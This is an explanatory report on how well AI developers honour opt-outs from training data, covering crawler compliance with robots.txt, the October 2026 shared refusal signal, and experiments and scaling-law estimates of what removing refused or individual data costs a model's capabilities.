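For a site that refuses completely, c was therefore close to 1 for the declared crawlers of OpenAI and Anthropic and close to 0 for ByteDance's. An earlier, smaller study cited by Kim and colleagues found the same pattern. Seven AI crawlers visited its test site. The operators of six had promised to respect robots.txt, and those crawlers did. Bytespider's operator had made no such promise, and the crawler ignored the file. GPTBot did badly under the folder rule, so a site that refuses training for only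 some of its pages can't rely on the 100% score. Kim and colleagues don't explain this result, but GPTBot may have been using an old copy of the file.

The experiment covers only one site, and some of the numbers are small (the full data set contains only 684 visits from ClaudeBot). The university exempted eight crawlers, including Google's and Microsoft's search crawlers, from the two strictest files, so the results don't show whether Google or Microsoft would have stayed out. There are also no separate results for Common Crawl's crawler, which gathers much of the web text that developers use.

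A scraper can also claim any name. Kim and colleagues looked for crawlers whose traffic came almost entirely from one network, with a few requests from elsewhere, and found signs of impersonation for 18 of them. Impersonation can explain only a little of the disobedience, since most of the 18 had fewer than five suspicious requests from each unexpected network. But a scraper that gives no recognisable name doesn't appear in the table, and a developer could be buying its output.

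Some crawlers don't check robots.txt often enough to notice a change. When the site was closed, 15 of 47 crawlers never requested the file. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI search crawlers and AI assistants checked it at least once in every week. A site owner's new refusal may therefore not take effect right away.

A widely quoted figure from 2026 on crawlers' requests for robots.txt isn't evidence that they disobey it. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from the company ScalePost on more than 50 publishers' sites. Crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days, and only 0.15% of them, about one in 670, were for robots.txt. A crawler that reads the file once a day and then fetches several hundred permitted pages would produce the same ratio while obeying every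 rule.

In another test, ChatGPT-User, an OpenAI crawler that opens pages to answer users' questions, broke a robots.txt rule. In March 2025, Cui and colleagues set up their own website, closed one folder to this crawler and asked ChatGPT to summarise a page inside it. The server log shows that the crawler requested robots.txt and then, within the same second, the forbidden page. OpenAI had promised in its documentation that the crawler would respect the file. Because the crawler fetched the page to answer a question, the incident doesn't show that refused text went into training.

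All of this evidence concerns websites. Outsiders cannot run a similar test on account opt-outs, because the company already holds the posts or chats and no server log shows which of them enter a training set. When one person opts out on Facebook or in ChatGPT, outsiders have to trust the company about c or rely on a regulator to check it.

### Other routes into the corpus

A developer whose own crawler obeys every opt-out can still end up with the excluded text, most obviously through copies, which k measures. A post quoted on a forum or an article republished by an aggregator stays in the training data unless the site hosting the copy also opts out. New York Times text, for example, has remained in a corpus after the removal of domains that had opted out.

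k depends partly on the order in which the developer cleans the data. Developers usually delete duplicate documents and keep one version of each. If the developer removes refused text first, a copy on another site survives. If the developer deletes duplicates first and happens to keep the refuser's version, applying the refusal then removes the last copy, and k falls to zero for that document. A person who refuses can't know which happened.

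The quantity u excludes what other people write about a refuser. A friend's account of her illness or a local newspaper's report on her shop belongs to the friend or the newspaper, so her opt-out doesn't remove it. Because the formula counts tokens, it can show that all her text was removed while plenty of information about her remains.

Licensing deals can reduce c to zero. A Reddit user who turns off training in ChatGPT has opted out for their chats but not for their Reddit posts, which Reddit licenses to OpenAI. Cui and colleagues add that resellers may crawl public pages and sell the text, so it can reach a developer even if the original site's robots.txt file blocks that developer's crawler.

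Developers can also download public archives that include pages from sites that block their crawlers. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites that blocked GPTBot completely but gave Common Crawl's crawler full access. The academic publisher Elsevier had refused both OpenAI and Google but let Common Crawl copy its site. FineWeb, a public training dataset made from Common Crawl's archive, contains 197,151 pages from sites whose written policies forbid AI training. The pages come from 75 of the 108 such sites the study checked, though some of the sites had never put a refusal in robots.txt.

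Rating a chat can override an account's opt-out, as it does at Anthropic. If refusers rate chats that contain 5% of their text, c can't be higher than 0.95 for that source. This small loss matters less for the total than for the individual refuser, who may have pressed thumbs-down on the conversation she would least like to share.

Text generated by older models is the hardest route to measure. Developers now use these models to write example answers and rephrase web pages for training. If an older model learned something from a person's posts before she opted out, that information can appear in the generated text, and a new model can learn it even if none of her sentences are in the corpus. A search for copied wording would miss this, so an estimate of k based on matching text is too low by an unknown amount.

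### The shared signal of October 2026

Until 2026, a site that wanted to refuse every developer had to write a separate rule naming each crawler. On 30 October that year, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they would honour one shared refusal in robots.txt, and Anthropic said it had begun building support. Kelley, who works on standards at Anthropic, set out the format the same day in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards.

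A robots.txt file consists of groups of rules, and each group normally begins with the name of a crawler. The new signal puts the name of a use there instead:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /recipes/
```

This invented example opts the whole site out of training except the recipes folder. As usual in robots.txt, the most specific matching path takes precedence. The signal adds no new commands, so many existing crawlers could process it with little change. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, considers this the signal's main advantage over a similar mechanism that the IETF's working group was already developing.

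No existing file contained the new group, so every site started with no preference under the new signal. Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a general rule for all crawlers doesn't count as a refusal of training. The default is therefore the same as before, and u will depend on how many sites add the lines. The earlier evidence on hosting companies suggests this could happen quickly if companies such as Shoptet add the group to the files they generate, but very slowly if each owner has to add it.

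The companies agreed on the wording of the signal but not on when to start or what it will cover:

| Company | When it starts | What a refusal covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Has begun implementing it, with no completion date | AI training |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | "Foundational" generative AI training |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Training, with a separate setting for grounding |
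| Google | Early 2027 | Training and grounding in Gemini apps, unless the site sets Google-Extended separately |

Grounding means giving a model current web pages while it answers a question, which lets it cite them. If a site uses the shared signal to refuse training by Google, then by default Gemini apps also cannot use it for grounding. Google's documentation describes no way to refuse training and keep grounding, according to Sasson, so some owners who object only to training may decide not to refuse. Microsoft lets owners choose separately for each page. Rijo reports that these choices do not affect ordinary search rankings at either company.

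OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* doesn't define "foundational". The IETF working group defines training as changing a generative model's learned parameters. OpenAI's phrase sounds narrower, as TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan* notes. If it covers pretraining but not post-training, text from a site that opts out could still shape how the model behaves. OpenAI also hasn't explained what happens when the shared signal and a rule for GPTBot conflict.

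The signal governs how developers use text, so a crawler may still copy every page on a site that refuses training, for search or for answering questions. The developer is supposed to leave those pages out of training. This makes compliance harder to check. Kim and colleagues could see from server logs whether a crawler had entered a closed site, but no log shows whether a developer later removed a page from its training data.

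The signal also can't raise c for text that developers have already collected, unless they choose to apply it retroactively. Paul Bannister, an executive at the media company Raptive whom Abu-Fadel quotes, objected that the four companies hadn't promised to stop buying from outside scrapers or using Common Crawl. Developers outside the group may not read the signal. According to the IETF working group's draft vocabulary, a recipient that hasn't implemented a signalling method remains unaware of preferences expressed through it. Meta had welcomed the signal by early November but hadn't committed to honouring it.

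Following the draft is voluntary, and it has no formal standing with the IETF. Cooper expects that it may still become the usual way to refuse training because of the four companies' size. Most of the largest American and European developers have also signed a voluntary EU code of practice that commits them to respecting machine-readable refusals.

At Microsoft, the change could even put some refused text back into training. Site owners have been able to refuse by adding NoArchive and NoCache tags to their pages, but Microsoft will stop treating these as refusals on 1 March 2027. Owners who do nothing will then have no refusal in force. Owners who switch to the new system gradually can lose refusals sooner on pages they haven't updated, because once Microsoft detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it ignores the old tags on all of that site's pages.

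## Testing what removal does to capabilities

A corpus can lose 8% of its text without the model getting noticeably worse, but a much smaller loss can leave the model without important knowledge. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of leaving out websites that refuse AI crawlers. They define the data compliance gap as the difference in performance between a model trained on everything and one trained only on text from sites that don't refuse.

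The same set of refusals can produce different capability gaps, depending on the test, the model's size and design, and the amount of training. The experiments described here removed whole websites, publishers' catalogues or collections of books. None removed the posts of people who had used an account opt-out, so the evidence on how individual opt-outs affect capabilities comes from a calculation.

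### Retraining and adding back

Fan and colleagues measured the gap in two ways. In the retraining test, they trained two models from scratch with the same design, settings and number of tokens but different corpora. This measures the gap directly, but each new question requires another full training run.

The add-back test takes less compute because its models share most of their training. The researchers trained one model almost to the end on compliant text (text from sites that haven't opted out), then copied it. One copy finished training on compliant text, and the others finished on a mixture that included some of the refused text. During this last stretch, the researchers gradually reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters. The copies shared the first 90 billion of 100 billion tokens in one version of the test, and the first 1.6 trillion of 1.7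 trillion in the other.

The add-back test only approximates the gap. The model trains on the refused text only in the last tenth or less of its training, so it gets much less of that text than it normally would, which makes the gap look smaller. But little training follows to overwrite what the model learns from the text, which could make the gap look larger. The test suits a developer who has a compliant model and is deciding whether to license the refused text.

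### What websites' refusals cost

Fan and colleagues used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages that a classifier had rated as educational. They applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to all of it, including pages collected years earlier, which removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and technology, or health. The overall mix of topics and formats still changed little. The share of news articles and of science and technology fell slightly, and the share of personal blogs rose.

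They then trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. To test what would happen if the whole news industry opted out, they trained a third model on the compliant corpus without 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the tokens. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Score from guessing | Trained on everything | Refusing sites removed | News publishers removed too |
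|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten benchmarks | | 42.5 | 42.8 | 42.6 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 50 | 52.2 | 57.5 | 55.2 |
| Average of the other nine | | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.0 | 32.0 | 31.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | about 25 | 34.1 | 32.8 | 35.1 |

(The row for the other nine benchmarks is calculated from the published scores. The ten scores for the last model actually average about 42.8, not the published 42.6.)

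The compliant model's small lead comes entirely from Winogrande, which tests pronoun resolution. Removing news and medical sites is unlikely to improve that skill, so the five-point difference is probably noise. On the other nine benchmarks, the model trained on everything is ahead by 0.3 points, also well within the noise. Removing the news publishers as well raised the ARC-Challenge score by 2.3 points, but this is probably noise too, since news articles are unlikely to make models worse at school science.

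These results rule out a large general loss for models of this size. They can't rule out a loss of a point or so on a particular benchmark, because each column comes from a single training run. The models were also weak. On four of the ten benchmarks (MMLU, Winogrande, CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA), the model trained on everything beat guessing by seven points or less, so removing data could not have lowered those scores much.

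All three models trained on 100 billion tokens, so these results don't include the effect of having less text to train on.

### Where the losses appeared

Fan and colleagues looked for narrower losses using Pinocchio, a collection of factual questions in several categories. The compliant model did noticeably worse in two of them: facts that appear in tables, lists and databases, and claims altered to fool a language model. Fan and colleagues suggest that tables are common on the science and biomedical sites that opt out, and that newspaper articles help a model resist false claims. They consider both explanations likely but didn't test either one separately.

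Removing all 1,158 news publishers did not measurably reduce performance on political claims and facts that change over time, the categories that should depend most on news. Other sites republish articles and report the same events, so the model can still learn the facts.

Medical text was harder to replace. In the add-back test, Fan and colleagues returned text from three groups of refusing sites, each in its natural proportion. The medical group, which includes WebMD, Healthline and the publisher BioMed Central, holds about 10 billion tokens. The news group holds about 1 billion and the maths and science group about 1.4 billion. After 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the scores on two tests of medical and scientific knowledge were:

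| Text added back at the end | PubMedQA (biomedical research) | Pinocchio's health and science questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 44.5 |
| News | 61.2 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 63.0 | 46.9 |
| Maths and science | 61.6 | 45.6 |

The medical text raised the scores by 1.6 and 2.4 points. The other two groups changed the PubMedQA score by at most 0.2 points and the Pinocchio score by up to 1.1, which gives a rough estimate of the noise. The medical gain is probably real, though small. It wasn't clear in the shorter version of the test, where medical text lowered the PubMedQA score by 0.4 points and raised the Pinocchio score by 0.6.

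The model saw only about 220 million medical tokens in the last 100 billion it trained on, if the medical pages kept their natural share of the 4.5 trillion tokens that Fan and colleagues used for this test. Opt-outs by a few publishers in a specialised field can apparently matter more than opt-outs by the whole news industry.

The results for maths and science are inconclusive because the benchmark mostly measures recall of facts, and models of this size are too weak for a fair test of reasoning. Fan and colleagues name model size as a key limitation and leave open whether the gap grows with larger models, which memorize more and faster. All seven also worked on Apertus, a model whose developers respected opt-outs, so they had a reason to hope for a small gap.

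### Copies that stay, and what the model can still recite

Many copies of the refused text stayed in the corpus after filtering. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that share at least 50 consecutive tokens with pages from three refusing sites. The share of documents matching the New York Times fell from 0.354% to 0.267%, so about three quarters of the matching documents survived. The share fell from 0.702% to 0.637% for Medical Xpress, a health news site, and from 0.539% to 0.348% for the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange.

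The New York Times matches mostly come from other sites, such as personal blogs, that reprint or quote its articles and don't refuse crawlers. Medical Xpress republishes other people's material, including university press releases, so many of its matches are to text it doesn't own. The Stack Exchange matches are mostly passages that its users quoted from elsewhere, including some lines of Poe's "The Raven". The percentages count a document that quotes one paragraph the same as a full copy, so they can't be used directly as k, the surviving share in the removal formula.

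Removing the original articles reduced word-for-word recall. Fan and colleagues took 12,800 New York Times articles, gave each model the first 256 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the real text. Their score for the longest passage reproduced exactly fell from 23.1 to 21.3, about 8%. The openly available 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 31.0, so both small models recited very little.

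Evidence that the compliant model also lost facts from the newspaper is weaker. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions written from the articles, the model trained on everything got 28.9% right and the compliant one 27.5%, while guessing would give 25%. That difference is 14 questions, about what chance could produce. The compliant model that trained for 1.7 trillion tokens scored 30.2%, so more training on permitted text made up for the difference. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o got 89.8% right without being shown the articles during the test. It may have trained on them, learned about the events elsewhere, or guessed well from the questions' wording.

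### Why small removals barely register

For removals too small to test, an assessor can use a scaling law, a formula that researchers fit to many training runs to predict a model's loss from its size and its data. The loss for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The best-known formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

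L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. No model can get below 1.69, because people's writing is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows.

Opt-outs affect only the third term. With 10 trillion tokens, D^0.28 is about 4,365, so the term is 410.7 / 4,365 = 0.0941. Removing 8% leaves 9.2 trillion tokens and raises the term to 0.0963, so the loss rises by about 0.002. The table shows the same calculation for the two platform examples from the previous section. As a check, the last column uses a second formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), whose constants come from training runs on a different corpus.

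| What disappears from a corpus of 10 trillion tokens | Share lost | Rise in loss (2022 formula) | Rise in loss (2023 formula) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts of users who opt out of one platform | 0.045% | 0.00001 | 0.000006 |
| Posts of users who don't opt in on the same platform | 1.4% | 0.0004 | 0.0002 |
| Text from websites that refuse | 8% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

These numbers are small for two reasons. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens, the data term is only about 5% of the total loss. And because the exponent is 0.28, removing 1% of the data raises that term by only about 0.28%. The 8% removal lowers the typical probability this model gives the correct next token from about 15.45% to 15.42%. Halving the corpus would raise the loss by 0.02.

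Comparing two ordinary training runs could not reveal a change of 0.002 in loss. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) checked their equipment by having several Norwegian institutions train the same small model on the same data. The final losses differed by less than 0.05, and the team considered the results almost identical. That tolerance is more than twenty times the effect of losing 8% of the text, and thousands of times the effect of one platform's opt-outs.

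The constants aren't very reliable. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the fit and found that it disagreed with the other two methods in the same 2022 work, partly because the fitting software had stopped too early. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse for models further from the runs used to fit it. That matters here because the main model Hoffmann and colleagues trained used 1.4 trillion tokens, a seventh of the amount in the table. But even if the data term were ten times too small, one platform's opt-outs would raise the loss by only about 0.0001.

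Scarce data is a bigger problem for the formula. Bryant and Liu (2026) point out in *Practical Scaling Laws* that researchers calibrated these laws on models that read plentiful text once. Developers who work in a small language, or have few conversations for post-training, often repeat their data. They therefore can't use the formula to estimate what they lose when opt-outs remove 1.6% of the post-training text, as in the chatbot example.

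The formula also treats all tokens as interchangeable, so it can't show which predictions got worse. Suppose the average loss rises by 0.00001. The loss could have risen very slightly on every token, or the probability of the right word could have dropped from 74% to 10% on one token in 200,000, with every other prediction as good as before. The model would then have lost something specific, perhaps the right dose of a rarely used drug. Fan and colleagues found their clearest drops in performance by testing medical questions separately.

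### A Norwegian test with a much larger removal

The Norwegian project is the best evidence on what happens when the removed text makes up a large part of the corpus. In 2023, organisations representing Norwegian publishers complained to the government that AI developers were using the publishers' material. The culture ministry asked the National Library to measure how much that material contributed. The library had digitised almost every Norwegian book and about 85% of the newspapers.

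De la Rosa and colleagues built a base corpus of 40 billion words that excluded the publishers' books and newspapers, and an extended corpus of 82 billion words that included them. Publishers' text supplied 26 billion words, or about 32% of the extended corpus. Most of the other new words were foreign-language text, which the team added to keep the languages in proportion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each corpus for the same number of tokens, about 256 billion, so training repeated the smaller corpus more often.

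Across 28 tasks in Norwegian, the model trained on the extended corpus scored an average of 6.73% higher than the base model. This is a relative gain over the base model's scores, so it can't be compared directly with the percentage points in the tables above. It also depends on a generous scoring rule, which took the best result for each task across several prompts and numbers of examples.

To see which kinds of text helped, the team trained copies of the base model for another 10,000 steps on different parts of the publishers' collection.

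| Text used for the extra training | Words in that collection | Average change from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Nonfiction books and newspapers | 20 billion | +6.52% |
| Newspapers | 9 billion | +6.37% |
| Books first written in Norwegian, and newspapers | 22 billion | +5.51% |
| Nonfiction books | 12 billion | +3.22% |
| Fiction | 5 billion | −1.40% |

These models had about 16% more training than the base model, so some of their gain may come from the extra training rather than from the kind of text. The order of the rows is therefore more informative than the size of the gains. Fiction lowered the average even with the extra training, although it made the model's own writing more varied. The tasks barely tested skill with dialogue or plot, and de la Rosa and colleagues call for new benchmarks that do.

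Newspapers accounted for nearly all the gain in the Norwegian study, while Fan and colleagues removed more than a thousand news publishers from an English corpus without a visible effect. Redundancy probably explains much of the difference. Many other sites copy, summarise and discuss English-language news. Norwegian has far fewer such sites, and the library's collection included paywalled articles that a web crawler would never reach. The Norwegian newspapers were also equal in size to more than a fifth of the base corpus, compared with about 4% for the English news publishers.

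The team then faced an actual refusal. It had planned to publish the base model, believing its agreements covered everything the model was trained on. After hearing the results, some rights-holders demanded a new reading of the agreements, and the team had to leave out about 1 billion words of newspapers, or 2.5% of the base corpus. New models trained without those articles performed on par with the originals. Removing 2.5% of the corpus was too small a loss to show up, even in a small language, whereas removing all of the publishers' text had a clear effect.

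Adding the publishers' text made very little difference when the team started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. The team couldn't say whether the difference was statistically significant. They suggest that Mistral had already seen so much text that adding more brought little benefit, or that it had already trained on similar material. Mistral's developer hasn't published the training corpus, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a Norwegian publisher who refuses a developer that starts from such a model will probably change the result less than the 6.73% suggests.

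### Books that one popular dataset happened to include

Commercial developers don't release matching models trained with and without a particular source, so researchers sometimes look for an accident that created a similar comparison. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) found one in Books3, a set of about 195,000 pirated books that a programmer packaged for training language models. They collected 12,916 books, about half of which were in Books3.

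Several commercial models had to fill in a hidden name in up to 100 short passages from each book. Each passage contained no other names. People score 0% on similar tests, so a right answer suggests that the model's training data included the book or something very close to it.

Books3 may hold books that people also discuss more online, which would make a simple comparison misleading, so Jia and Nagaraj used the publication year. Books3 came from a pirate library that collected books from certain years especially well, so a book from 2013 was far more likely to be in Books3 than a book from 2022. They calculated how much of the difference in scores followed this pattern. The method assumes that publication year affects the scores only through Books3, which is doubtful for the newest books, since people have had less time to write about them. Adjusting for the number of reviews and ratings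 on Goodreads barely changed the results.

| Model | Average score on all books | Gain from being in Books3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 points |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 points |
| Llama 3.1, larger version | 15% | 1.3 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 points |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 points |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 4% | none detectable |

The smallest model gained nothing, which fits the worry that tests on small models miss effects that larger ones would show. The gain was also larger for books with few reviews. For the most popular books, with more than 1,000 reviews, the gain was negative, which Jia and Nagaraj find puzzling. The web has many reviews, summaries and quotations of popular books, so a model can learn their characters' names without the full text. An obscure author's opt-out would probably change what a model knows about her book more than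 a bestselling author's would.

Jia and Nagaraj treat Meta's use of Books3 to train Llama as confirmed. For developers that haven't disclosed their sources, the pattern is only indirect evidence that they used Books3 or a similar collection. The study also concerns whole books, and the value of a single book is a separate question.

Jia and Nagaraj write that access to Books3 improves the "performance" of GPT models by 21% to 23%. That figure is a gain of two or three points on a test of filling in hidden names, divided by a very low starting score. In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects to their description, arguing that the test measures memorization and shows almost nothing about how well a model summarises, translates or reasons. He is right that the figure doesn't show a gain in general ability. But a narrow test is still useful for assessing opt-outs,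 because it can show whether a model lost something specific.

### Models trained only on openly licensed text

The removals described so far left most of the web in place. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes a much stricter selection. Its 8-terabyte corpus draws on 30 sources and includes only text that is in the public domain or released by its owner under an open licence, such as research papers, government documents, old books, code and Wikipedia. This resembles an opt-in rule more than an opt-out one, although many people who chose an open licence weren't thinking about AI training at the time.

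They used it to train two models with 7 billion parameters, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The first beat older models of the same size and training budget, including Meta's first Llama, on more than half the benchmarks, and did especially well on code and exam-style knowledge. The second was competitive with Llama 2. This suggests a developer can build a respectable model without the refused text, but other teams trained the older models with different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

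A controlled experiment in the same work comes closer to measuring a compliance gap. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models, each on 28 billion tokens from a different corpus. The model trained on open text did best on MMLU and ARC, probably because its corpus contains a lot of scholarly writing. On most of the other benchmarks it scored lower than a model trained on FineWeb web pages. The gap was significant on HellaSwag, PIQA and CommonsenseQA, which test everyday common sense, such as choosing a sensible ending to a description of someone doing a household task.

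Kandpal and colleagues point to research suggesting that HellaSwag scores depend most on text about subjects such as hobbies and sports, and on personal blogs and tutorials. Their corpus contains little of this text, which ordinary people write. If a change of default removed most individuals' posts, it would be sensible to check whether models got worse at everyday common sense.

Because the supply of open text is also limited, Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some sources up to 16 times to reach 2 trillion tokens, which they think hurt the model's performance. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size that they also tested, trained on 36 trillion tokens and did better on most benchmarks. An opt-in rule across the whole web could therefore affect a developer far more than websites' refusals, which have removed 8% of English corpora, because there might not be enough text left for the training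 run.

### Refusals applied to a large model

Apertus was also trained without websites that had opted out. Its bigger version has 70 billion parameters, about 47 times as many as the models Fan and colleagues trained, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano and colleagues report that it comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual benchmarks, and in several settings beats models whose developers publish the weights but not the data.

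Apertus shows that a developer can respect refusals and still build a competitive large model. But the team never trained a version on the refused text, so the effect of removing it is unknown. Apertus also differs from its rivals in many other ways. About 40% of its training text isn't in English, and the developers used an unusual training objective to limit memorization. They also suspect that they set the learning rate too low for the 70-billion-parameter model, which could easily have affected performance more than removing 8% of the English tokens.

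The filter didn't catch every refusal either. The developers checked the robots.txt files of only the million English and million non-English domains with the most text, and they kept a site's pages if it had gone offline or its file wasn't available. Smaller sites, including many personal blogs, stayed in the corpus whatever their files contained.

A matching Apertus trained on everything would settle the question for websites, but it would take a great deal of computing. The Norwegian team needed about 50,000 GPU-hours to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to parameters times tokens, so the matching Apertus would take nearly 600 times as much, or about 29 million GPU-hours at the same efficiency.

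The add-back test would take about a tenth of that. The Apertus developers have published checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and the scripts that prepare the data. An assessor could start from a checkpoint near 13.5 trillion tokens, finish the training with the refused medical and scientific pages put back, and compare the result with the existing Apertus model.

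## Measuring what one person's data contributes

Testing one person's opt-out directly would take as much computation as testing the refusals of every website, because the developer has to repeat the whole training run however little text is missing. For a model like Apertus, that means millions of GPU-hours. In the direct method, called leave-one-out retraining, researchers compare a model trained on all the data with one trained on everything except one item, usually a sentence, a document or a book. None of the studies described here removed everything that one person had written, so a figure for a person has to be calculated rather than measured directly.

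A prolific writer might contribute one million tokens, which is about 750,000 words, or seven or eight novels. That is one ten-millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus, and the 2022 scaling formula predicts that removing it would raise the loss by about 0.0000000026. If two training runs on identical data typically differed by 0.001, an assessor would have to average about 300 billion runs with her text and as many without it to distinguish its effect from chance. Testing the models on something only she wrote about might reveal a difference after a few runs, but the assessor would have to know what to ask. Measuring a million users separately would take a million more models.

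### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates the leave-one-out effect from a model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trace the idea to robust statistics in the 1970s and to Koh and Liang, who adapted it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation needs these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | The number of training examples |
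| L(z) | The model's loss on one training example, z |
| ∇L(z) | The gradient of that loss: for each parameter, how fast the loss on z rises as the parameter increases |
| H | The Hessian: how sharply the average loss over all the examples curves around the trained parameters. Where the curve is steep, the rest of the data hold a parameter firmly in place |
| H⁻¹ | The inverse of H, which turns a push on the parameters into the distance they move |
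| f and ∇f | An output, such as the probability of a right answer, and how fast it rises as each parameter increases |

1. Training looks for the parameters that make the average loss as small as possible. At that point the average loss has no slope, because any slope would mean that a small step could still lower it.
2. Give one example, z, a little extra weight, ε. Its loss now pushes on the parameters with a slope of ε∇L(z), and they move until the rest of the data push back equally hard.
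3. Moving the parameters by a small amount Δ changes the slope of the average loss from zero to about HΔ. The two pushes balance when HΔ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. Each example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The minus signs cancel, and the parameters move by (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z).
5. The output changes by its own slope times that movement:

change in f ≈ (1/n) ∇f · H⁻¹∇L(z)

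Suppose a model has one parameter, its guess at how many minutes a repair takes, and five people have reported times of 20, 22, 24, 26 and 58 minutes. The loss on each report is half the squared error, so the best guess is the mean, 30. For the person who reported 58, the gradient is 30 − 58 = −28. With this loss H is 1, and ∇f is also 1 because the model's output is the guess itself. The formula predicts that removing this person changes the guess by (1/5) × (−28) = −5.6 minutes.

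Removing the unusual report and retraining on the other four lowers the model's guess from 30 to 23. The estimated change was −5.6, which is a fifth too small because this person supplied a fifth of the data. With 1,000 reports, the estimate would be only 0.1% too small. Removing the report of 26 instead gives an estimated change of +0.8 and a true change of +1, so the unusual report moved the guess seven times as far as the ordinary one.

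### What attribution has found in language models

Data attribution means tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data. In 2023, Grosse, Bae and colleagues at Anthropic applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, far larger than those in any earlier attempt. They estimated that, for the largest model, the most influential 1% of the text sequences they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the total influence, depending on the prompt. Nobody retrained that model to check the estimates. The estimated influence is highly concentrated, but 1% of a large sample of web text still comes from many writers.

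*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) studies a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, but searches its entire pretraining corpus of more than 160 billion tokens. The researchers asked the model about facts and used a method called TrackStar to find the passages that had most influenced each answer. They tested a passage by training the model on it for one extra step and measuring how much the probability of the right answer rose. It rose more with TrackStar's passages than with those found by BM25, a standard keyword search formula that doesn't use the model. But BM25 was better at finding passages that state the fact.

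Some of the passages that influenced the model's answers did not state the fact and only made the answer a likelier guess, for instance by making a name more familiar. This matters to someone who wants to know whether their page taught a model something. If one person writes that a minor painter was born in Lyon, part of the model's confidence in that fact may come from thousands of pages about other people born in Lyon. Passages that influenced an answer and passages that stated it overlapped more as the model and its training corpus grew.

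Sindlinger and colleagues also report that, for models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents that support a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases.

Most of these tests assume that a passage with a high score contributed, and Sindlinger and colleagues checked this by retraining models. They chose a property, such as a rule of English grammar or the fact that Warsaw is Poland's capital. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another on only the sentences without the property, to confirm that the model had learned it from the removed sentences. Then they checked whether the influence scores picked out those sentences. On average the high-scoring sentences were relevant, but many didn't contain the property, and the mix varied with the method, the model's size and the kind of property. The models were small, trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens.

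The most accurate estimates come from *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), which works backwards through every training step to calculate exactly how a tiny change in each example's weight would have changed one chosen output. Ilyas and Engstrom tested it by removing random parts of the training data, retraining, and comparing the predicted losses with the real ones. When they removed 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, the predicted and real losses had a correlation of 0.97, while the best earlier methods did no better than random guessing. On a small image model, the correlation was 0.96 for MAGIC and 0.25 for the earlier methods.

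In those experiments, the researchers fine-tuned a fairly small model and removed examples at random. One person's examples tend to resemble each other, so the effect of removing all of them may be harder to predict. A high correlation shows that the changes were predictable, but they could still have been tiny.

For each output studied, MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and it gives the influence of every training example on that output. It therefore suits someone asking who contributed to one particular answer. Leave-one-out retraining takes less computing for finding one person's effect on every output, because it requires only one extra model, but the effect must be large enough to see.

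### Where the estimates go wrong

The formula assumes that training ended at the lowest point of a smooth curve. Sindlinger and colleagues explain that neural networks usually break this assumption, because developers rarely train them until the loss stops falling, and the loss curves downwards in some directions around the final parameters. Researchers can adjust H to get a usable answer, but the adjusted formula no longer estimates the leave-one-out effect.

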